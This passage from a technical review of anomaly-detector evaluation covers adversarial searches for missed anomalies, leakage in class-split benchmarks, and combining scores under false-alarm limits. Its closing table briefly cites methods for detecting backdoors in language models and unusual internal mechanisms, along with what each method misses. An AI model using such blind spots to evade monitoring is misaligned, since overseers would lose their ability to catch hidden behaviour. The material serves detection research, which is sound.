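Choosing a detector by testing it on synthetic anomalies has the same weakness. In *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to blend pairs of normal images into synthetic anomalies, which they used to choose among ten pretrained encoders. When each of 200 bird species in turn was the normal class, this method picked the best encoder for 109 of them. On industrial defects, it picked the best encoder for 2 of the 15 MVTec AD categories and none of the 12 in another collection, which is about as good as guessing. On MVTec AD, always using the largest encoder gave a higher average AUROC than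 this method (0.733 against 0.706).

More realistic defects seem to lead to better choices. In a smaller comparison by Pröll and colleagues, choosing with their edited images gave a regret of 0.010, compared with 0.027 for noise-shaped texture patches and 0.038 for the best single configuration. But even realistic defects cover only the kinds that someone has imagined. An engineer can approximate an unforeseen defect by withholding one kind from all design decisions and using it only in the final test.

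### Searching for anomalies that score as normal

A fixed test set contains only a few versions of each anomaly. A detector may recognise a damaged screw in every test photograph but miss the damage when the screw is tilted and the light is slightly blue. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, search for such cases automatically.

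The search needs a generator G that maps a short vector z to an image that is certainly an anomaly. Yoon and colleagues used three kinds. The first rotates, shifts, scales and shears an existing anomaly. The second changes an existing anomaly's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third is a GAN trained on a collection of anomalies, which can produce new ones. The aim is to find the z that gives the lowest anomaly score, s(G(z)).

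Simple downhill search often gets stuck, so they use a random walk that visits vectors with a probability density proportional to

exp(−s(G(z))),

after rescaling s to have a standard deviation of 1 on normal images. The walk always accepts a proposed step that lowers the score. It accepts a step that raises the score by 1 with probability e^(−1), or about 37%, which lets it leave one low point and find a deeper one. For each detector and generator, they ran 5,000 walks of 2,000 steps and kept the lowest-scoring image from each.

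The normal data were CIFAR-10 images, and the anomalies were house numbers (SVHN) or faces (CelebA). Six of the 14 detectors had an AUROC above 0.99 on ordinary house numbers, so the standard test could hardly tell them apart. The search produced much larger differences, as these AUROCs show for five of the detectors:

| Detector | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, moved or distorted | House numbers, recoloured | House numbers, GAN | Faces, ordinary | Faces, GAN |
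|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.484 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 | 0.992 | 0.736 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.771 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 | 0.796 | 0.046 |
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.935 | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.005 | 0.874 | 0.098 |

CSI combines several scores on features learned without class labels, and ATOM is a classifier trained on outliers chosen for their difficulty. CSI held up well against distortion and recolouring, probably because its training uses similar changes. The Mahalanobis distance tended to rate pink and cyan images as normal, although Yoon and colleagues had tuned it on 1,000 images of house numbers. This pattern can be more useful to an engineer than the AUROC because it identifies an aspect to add to the list.

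These figures do not estimate how often a detector fails in normal use. If a detector misses only one in 1,000 variants of an anomaly, 2,000 independent tries have about an 86% chance of finding a miss. The search is therefore most relevant when a single miss would have serious consequences or when someone may be trying to evade the detector.

The results also depend on the generator, and even a perfect result would apply only to anomalies that the chosen generators can produce. The GAN sometimes produced images that looked like noise, but Yoon and colleagues kept these images because they were still clearly not normal. The researchers left out Likelihood Regret because it was too slow for so many evaluations.

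In the screw factory, an engineer could start from photographs of damaged screws and vary the angle, position and lighting within the range that might occur in use. Someone then has to check that the damage is still visible in the lowest-scoring images, because a low score is not a detector fault if the rotation has hidden the damage.

### Class-split benchmarks

Many published AUROCs come from class-split benchmarks, which hold out one class of a labelled dataset as the anomaly and train the detector on the others. Ngo et al. and Han et al. tested their GAN detectors this way on CIFAR-10. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat et al., 2026) argues that such benchmarks can be unreliable when the held-out class overlaps the normal ones.

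They measure the overlap by a leakage index. For each input i, let N(i) be its k nearest neighbours in pixel values or in an encoding, and let yᵢ be its class. The leakage of the input is the share of those neighbours that belong to another class,

ℓ(i) = (1/k) Σ_{j∈N(i)} 1[yⱼ ≠ yᵢ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The index L is the average of ℓ(i) over all m inputs,

L = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(i).

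If ten equally common classes were completely mixed, L would be about 0.9.

Ascárate and colleagues tested detectors on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They held out each class in turn and applied a nearest-neighbour distance, an isolation forest and the local outlier factor to both the pixels and the codes of a VAE. The table averages the results over these three scores. A class is inverted if its AUROC is below 0.5, meaning the detector tends to rank it as more normal than the normal data. It is near chance if its AUROC is within 0.05 of 0.5. The last column gives the share of classes that are near chance or on the opposite side of 0.5 from most classes.

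| Dataset | Scored vector | Leakage | Inverted | Near chance | Variance of AUROC | Inconsistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.2428 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.0194 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Codes | 0.2346 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.0224 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.7609 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.0162 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Codes | 0.7885 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.0185 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.7815 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.0068 | 0.63 |
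| Imagenette | Codes | 0.8363 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.0092 | 0.63 |

On CIFAR-10 codes, the detector scored half of the held-out classes as more normal than the normal data. Reversing the score would not help, because it would misrank the other half, and the engineer does not know which kind of anomaly will come next. Compression is not the only cause, since 43% of the classes already had this problem when scored on pixels.

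The datasets with high leakage had the most inversions, but leakage does not explain all of them. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of inverted cases rose from 0.03 in pixels to 0.23 in codes (from one to seven of the 30 combinations of class and score), even though leakage fell slightly.

Inversion can occur without any leakage. Suppose normal inputs form a dense cluster, with neighbours 0.1 apart, and a sparse one, with neighbours 1 apart. The held-out class forms its own dense cluster at a distance of 0.5 from the dense normal one. Every input's nearest neighbours belong to its own class, so the leakage is zero. But the held-out inputs are closer to normal data than the inputs in the sparse cluster are to each other. If the sparse cluster contains 80% of the normal data, a nearest-neighbour distance has an AUROC of about 0.2. An oracle would separate the held-out class perfectly, so the low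 AUROC is due to the score, not the encoding.

A published average over held-out classes can therefore be hard to interpret. An average of 0.55 could mean 0.55 for every class, or 0.7 for five classes and 0.4 for the other five. Readers need the result for each class to distinguish these cases and to count how many classes fall below 0.5. A low figure does not prove that the encoding discarded the class, and a high figure for one class is weak evidence about another. Ascárate and colleagues did not test the reverse design, with one normal class and all the others as anomalies, where the normal data are less varied.

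Rankings of detectors are fragile too. Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors on 690 datasets in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* and found that the order depended heavily on the datasets and settings they used. They recommend at least 200 datasets for a benchmark study. An engineer inspecting one product gains more from testing detectors carefully on that product than from knowing which one leads on two or three public datasets.

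### The cost of combining scores

Detectors with different designs often miss different anomalies. Yoon and colleagues tested each detector on images that another had missed, and found that outlier exposure and CSI each detected the other's worst failures. Detectors with similar designs were more likely to miss the same images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) found that two scores plotted together could separate out-of-distribution images better than either score alone.

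But each additional detector also brings false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, one million inputs contain 100 anomalies. Detectors A and B each raise false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 normal inputs, or 9,999 inputs, independently of each other. A catches 60 anomalies and B catches 50, including 30 that both catch. If an alarm from either detector counts, the pair catches 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 anomalies. About 100 normal inputs set off both detectors, so the pair raises false alarms on about 9,999 + 9,999 − 100, or roughly 19,900, normal inputs.

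The last two rows of the table also depend on the assumptions that each detector's scores follow one bell curve for normal inputs and another of equal width for anomalies, and that the two detectors remain independent on anomalies.

| Rule | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, 1% false alarms | 60 | 9,999 |
| B alone, 1% false alarms | 50 | 9,999 |
| Alarm from A or B | 80 | about 19,900 |
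| Alarm from both A and B | 30 | about 100 |
| Alarm from A or B, thresholds set for 1% in total | about 70 | about 10,000 |
| A alone, threshold lowered to about 2% | about 70 | about 19,900 |

To keep the total at 1%, each detector may raise false alarms on only about 0.5% of normal inputs. A then catches about 50 anomalies and B about 40, with 20 in common, so the pair catches about 70. At the same total false alarm rate, adding B therefore gains 10 anomalies, not 20. With other score distributions, the gain could be larger, or the pair could do worse than A alone. For example, if B found only anomalies that A already catches, tightening A's threshold to add B would reduce the number caught.

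The engineer can set the thresholds with normal data alone. For each score, let n be the number of held-out normal inputs and r the number of them that score at least as high as the new input. The conformal p-value is

p = (r + 1)/(n + 1).

If new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, each has at most a 0.5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.005 or less from a given detector. Raising an alarm when either of two detectors gives such a p-value therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, even if the detectors are not independent. This requires at least 199 held-out normal inputs, because a smaller set cannot produce a p-value that low. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) develops a way to combine several scores using such p-values while keeping false alarms within a limit set in advance.

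Controlling false alarms does not ensure detection. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) states that the power of a combined test still depends on the anomalies, and that combining should help most where one of the statistics fails. The engineer should therefore choose scores that fail for different reasons, such as a distance in the code and a reconstruction error, or scores from the two encoders in the domain filter of Yang and colleagues.

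### Matching the detector to the anomaly

The table gives a starting point for each kind of anomaly. Its figures come from different datasets and cannot be compared between rows, so the engineer still has to test the chosen detector on the product or model in question.

| Anomaly feared | Score and encoder to try | What it can still miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small damage to a familiar object | Mahalanobis distance on all components of pretrained features, or distances between image patches | Damage that the pretrained features do not register | On MVTec AD, AUROC of 0.967 for the Mahalanobis distance (Rippel and colleagues) and 0.991 for patch distances (cited by Sivaprasad and Fritz) |
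| An input from a different domain | Nearest-neighbour distance on frozen, general-purpose features | New classes within the normal domain | Yang and colleagues: FPR@95 of 0.9% for other domains but 79.7% for new classes |
| A new class among known ones | Highest logit, or a comparison of features with class means | Classes that share most features with a known class | Garrepalli: highest logit at 0.776 on CIFAR-10 and 0.717 on CIFAR-100, with oracles at 0.905 and 0.789 |
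| A broad change in noisy measurements | Distance or local density in an autoencoder's code | Changes that the code discards | *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning*: local outlier factor rose from 0.660 on spectra to 0.916 on codes at the highest noise level |
| Added content, such as a lesion | Reconstruction error with a small code | Faint changes, and content that the decoder can rebuild | Cai and colleagues: AUROC on one set of chest X-rays rose from 0.605 to 0.729 with a smaller code |
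| Images from an unrelated collection, with only a VAE available | Likelihood Regret | Anomalies for which the encoder already chooses the best code | Xiao and colleagues: 0.988 for digits against clothing, but 0.691 for scenes against CIFAR-10 |
| An ordinary answer from a language model for an unusual reason | Several scores on activations and attribution features, across layers | Mechanisms that barely change the scored activations | Johnston and colleagues: near-perfect on most arithmetic tasks, near chance on some others |
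| A backdoor in a language model | Correlation of losses with those of trusted examples under small weight changes | Mechanisms that rely on the same weights as trusted behaviour | Keenan and colleagues: 0.982 for a trigger that the best activation-based score detected at 0.761 |
| Something nobody has listed | Two detectors with different encoders or training, under one false-alarm limit | Anomalies that look normal to both | Yoon and colleagues: outlier exposure and CSI recognised each other's worst cases |
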